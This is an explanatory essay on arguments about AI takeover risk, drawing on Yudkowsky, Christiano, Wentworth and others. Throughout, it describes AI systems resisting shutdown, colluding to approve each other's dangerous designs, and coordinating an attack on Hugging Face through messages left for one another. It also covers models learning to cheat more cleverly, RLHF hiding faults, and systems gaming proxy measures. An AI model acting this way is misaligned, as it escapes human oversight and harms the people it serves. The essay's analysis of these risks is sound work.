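The calculation assumes an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected score, and today's language models may not be like that. People shut them down every day. Christiano argues that the attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover, but that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. The evidence for the assumption is therefore still mostly theoretical. Yudkowsky expects much of the reasoning behind resistance to shutdown to appear only at high levels of intelligence. If he is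 right, the absence of resistance today proves little about more intelligent systems, but his claim is hard to test before those systems exist.

### Plans that the system devises itself

Yahoo's editors limited the loss from any choice by approving the articles beforehand. If a superintelligence devised its own plans, its operators could not approve the options in advance and would have to judge each plan when it arrived. Yudkowsky thinks they would be unable to, because the plan would rely on facts they did not know. Similarly, someone in the thirteenth century could study the design of an air conditioner and still not understand why the air comes out cold.

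*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) gives an example of how help from an AI can go wrong even if the AI is honest. Wentworth imagines asking an AI for a cheap fusion generator that he could build in his garage. The design works, he shares it online, and the world gets clean power. But the generator can also easily be turned into a bomb. The AI would have told him this if he had asked, but he never thought to.

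Wentworth argues against relying on the AI to suggest the questions, using the example of a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder. To the lord, the process looks like a strange ceremony with manure and coal. One adviser warns that the powder will explode, while another claims that the ceremony lets people see distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to judge between them, however long they argue. He could try the recipe himself, but he would be mixing explosives by a procedure he doesn't understand.

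Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. A computer can verify each line of a formal mathematical proof that no person could have discovered, so developers could accept only outputs that can be checked this way from a superintelligence. They could then reject errors before acting on them, but they would give up most of what the system could do. Yudkowsky objects that other developers would not accept the same limit, and that one of them would soon build a dangerous system anyway.

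### Copies that share one flaw

A recommender's random errors partly cancel out over many decisions. Errors cancel out much less across copies of one AI system, because every copy shares the original's flaws.

If each of a million separately designed systems had a 1% chance of a dangerous flaw, about 10,000 would have one, and the other 990,000 could help detect them. If the million were copies of one system, there would be a 99% chance that none had the flaw and a 1% chance that they all did. The expected number of flawed systems is 10,000 in both cases, but if the copies are flawed, there is no sound system among them to help detect the problem.

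Companies could have AI systems from different developers check one another. Yudkowsky thinks this stops working once the systems are intelligent enough to reason about each other's code. In his example, one system secretly aims to make paperclips and another secretly aims to make staples. The first checks the second's designs and approves a dangerous one in return for half the universe. This bargain requires each system to verify the other's commitment, which Yudkowsky says human-level systems could not do. Weaker systems may not need this verification to coordinate. OpenAI's agents coordinated their attack on Hugging Face by leaving each other messages.

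According to Shapira's *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Prakash Narayanan, who co-hosts a show about AI, thinks no single AI can take control of the future because AI has many competing players and somebody has to pay for every data centre. Yudkowsky, by contrast, expects twenty superintelligences with different aims to cooperate and leave humanity out. Competition protects people as long as AI systems depend on human money and consent, but it protects them less if the systems come to control the money. Neither man can demonstrate what such systems would do, and that uncertainty alone makes Narayanan's estimate of a "literally zero" chance of doom hard to defend.

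### Harm that outruns retraining

Christiano's guarantee for low-stakes settings is useful only if a system can do little damage before engineers retrain it. The damage it could do in that time depends partly on how quickly AI improves, because a company might not discover a fault until several stronger systems had replaced the faulty one.

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) warns that AI systems doing AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. Its authors include AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced systems. Automation could add the equivalent of millions more, because developers can copy an AI researcher and run the copies in parallel. These AI researchers would help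 build better successors, which would do the same.

Whether this loop speeds up or dies out depends on whether the AI researchers' speed grows faster than the difficulty of their research, which rises as the easy discoveries run out. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months to build the next, and each generation works twice as fast as the one before. The table shows what happens if each generation takes 1.5 times as much work to build as the last, and if it takes three times as much.

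| Generation | Time needed if work grows 1.5 times | Time needed if work grows 3 times |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9 months | 18 months |
| Fifth | 3.8 months | 5 years |
| Tenth | 27 days | 38 years |

The same doubling of speed leads to explosive progress in the middle column and stagnation in the right-hand column. OpenAI took up to 54 days to identify its agent's breach of the Medicare service. Two new generations could have appeared in that time at the pace of the tenth generation in the middle column.

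Tasks that AI cannot do also slow the loop. If a tenth of the work still takes people as long as before, even infinitely fast machines could make research at most ten times faster. Chan and colleagues accept that hardware limits, work that is hard to automate and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek report that draws on Axios. They nevertheless think preliminary evidence suggests that the loop could overcome these obstacles.

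They cite Anthropic's statement that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. In November, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the outside research organisation METR reported that the pace of AI development there was very roughly twice that of previous years, mostly because of help from AI. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. A doubled pace is also much slower than years of progress in a month.

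Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, though he speaks only for himself. He would put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He stresses that this figure is a personal judgement and that nobody has a model that could produce one.

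Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at slightly less than half, and worries that some people now expect superintelligence that year. *Mother Jones* reports that even people who fear such extreme risks generally agree the dangers are more likely a few years away than a few months.

Having time to correct a system helps only if people use that time to find what is wrong. In an interview quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano doubts that current risk assessment would detect when things started to go wrong. He also thinks waiting could be risky for a company that had built a very powerful system, because someone could steal the system in the meantime. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's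 prediction that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow. They would then have to rely on AI systems to review other AI systems.

### Learning from weaker systems

Even if developers get only one critical try, they will not come to it knowing nothing. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, they will see early forms of many problems in systems too weak to do lasting harm, and can study how those problems change as capability grows. Similarly, an engineer who has tested a hundred bridges of increasing length gets only one first try at the longest, but has evidence from the earlier ones about how it will behave.

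Yudkowsky agrees that weaker systems can provide all sorts of information, but he doubts that it will cover what matters. He expects some problems to appear only when a system is dangerous, and several to appear at once if its abilities jump. The disagreement is therefore about how much of the evidence from weaker systems will apply to dangerous ones. The optimist's case is stronger if abilities rise slowly and steadily.

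An optimist can add that developers don't have to wait for dangerous problems to appear. They can deliberately train a flawed model, such as one that misbehaves only when its input suggests that nobody is watching, and test whether their methods expose it. They can then work every day on a problem that looked impossible to study safely. Yudkowsky accepts that this would help, but only if developers foresee every dangerous problem and produce it early in the right form. That condition is demanding, but developers no longer have to solve the problems they do find this way on the first try.

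More troublingly, repeated fixes may make problems harder to see. Wentworth describes a software executive who rewards programmers for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop the software from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves but customers are no better off. He considers RLHF "uniquely terrible" because it similarly rewards answers in which people see nothing wrong, which removes some faults and hides others. He thinks this can happen even in weak systems, because training selects for whatever mistakes the judges overlook.

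Companies have always had incentives of this kind, and humanity has survived them. Wentworth replies that nobody could easily wipe out the species with twentieth-century abilities. There is already some evidence that AI training hides faults as well as removing them. Christiano and Wiblin say that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. Still, researchers know about this, so they can sometimes catch it. They would learn most by keeping some tests out of training, so that a model gets no reward for passing them.

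### A world that changes slowly

Another reply is that AI may improve quickly, but its effects will probably arrive slowly. A system that designs a new drug still needs laboratories, trials and a factory. Hospitals and banks take years to change how they work, and they are unlikely to hand over important decisions to software they have not tried. During those years people can strengthen their defences and pass laws. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that some observers have similar doubts about the research itself, and see AI that helps with it as another ordinary software tool.

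This argument is strong for most of the economy, and part of it appears even in the paper by Chan and colleagues. According to Moskovsky Komsomolets' *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026), a Russian report based on *The Guardian*, they acknowledge that breakthroughs may take time to have an effect because somebody has to build supply chains first.

But the most dangerous uses may be the ones that spread fastest. An AI company can use a new model for its own research the day training ends, without waiting for a hospital to adopt it or a regulator to approve it. Software attacks, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, do not require new factories. Competition could also make people less cautious. Christiano told BetaKit that not using these systems carries risks when rival companies and countries use them.

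Slow institutions can be dangerous if events outpace them. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), consider a century of technological progress within a few years, which would bring a rapid succession of decisions that are hard to reverse. If that progress took five years, a government that needed two years to write a law would face the equivalent of forty years of change before the law took effect.

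### Goals that are nearly right

A superintelligence might also have slightly wrong goals and do no great harm. People mostly get along with neighbours whose values differ from their own. Language models have learned a lot about what people approve of, so the difference between a superintelligence's goals and ours could be modest.

A person with somewhat odd values is usually harmless partly because other people can stop them, but the argument concerns a system that nobody could stop. The risk also depends on how hard the system optimises. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that under some conditions, optimising a proxy that omits something people value can do unlimited damage, but an assistant that uses ordinary means to do ordinary tasks does not optimise nearly that hard. The reply is therefore convincing for systems with limited ambitions and limited power, but a small error could still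 be disastrous in an unstoppable system that pursues its goals to the limit.

### Losing control one small step at a time

The danger discussed so far comes from a few decisive actions. In his 2021 essay on low-stakes alignment, Christiano considers a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps over thousands of days. He thinks AI could still cause enormous trouble there, because if people cannot understand what the systems are doing, their situation can get worse through many small changes, none of which they can evaluate.

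An earlier essay by Christiano, *What failure looks like*, explains how this could happen. Wentworth quotes its example of a voter named Bob. Anyone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whatever works. Helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice is harder to improve this way, because no quick result shows whether the help was good. AI trained by trial and error will therefore improve faster at persuading Bob than at helping him.

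The same gap exists wherever a society relies on measurements. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year, victims report 600 of them, and the city asks an AI system to reduce reported crime. The system makes the report form slightly longer, then answers calls slightly more slowly, until victims report only 400. Recorded burglaries have fallen by a third, but there are still 1,000 burglaries a year. Each change was minor and an official could have reversed it in a minute, but an official looking at the figures would have seen no reason to.

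At first, people notice such failures and improve the measurements. Christiano expects this to get harder as the systems grow more complex, until people need AI to find the faults, and that AI is pursuing measurable targets too. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Suppose each of 1,000 decisions hands AI systems half a percent of whatever influence people still have. People would keep about 61% of their original influence after 100 decisions and less than 1% after all 1,000.

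So a system can be unsafe even if no single action can do much harm. This is consistent with Christiano's formula, which assumes a correct training objective. The city's objective was faulty, so losses grow with every decision. Faster retraining would only make the system better at lowering the number of reports.

Casper thinks a gradual loss of this kind is the most likely path. He worries that a handful of companies could control extremely powerful AI and leave the public enfeebled. This could happen even if each system did exactly what its owner wanted.

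Societies have corrected slow harms before. Wentworth's example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but damaged people's brains. A laboratory test would have had to run for decades on a large scale to reveal the problem, but researchers eventually found it and governments banned the fuel. This was possible because the petrol had no influence over the scientists' measurements or the laws. If AI systems collected the evidence, summarised it for officials and advised voters on how to interpret it, a fault in those systems would affect the institutions that were supposed to discover it.
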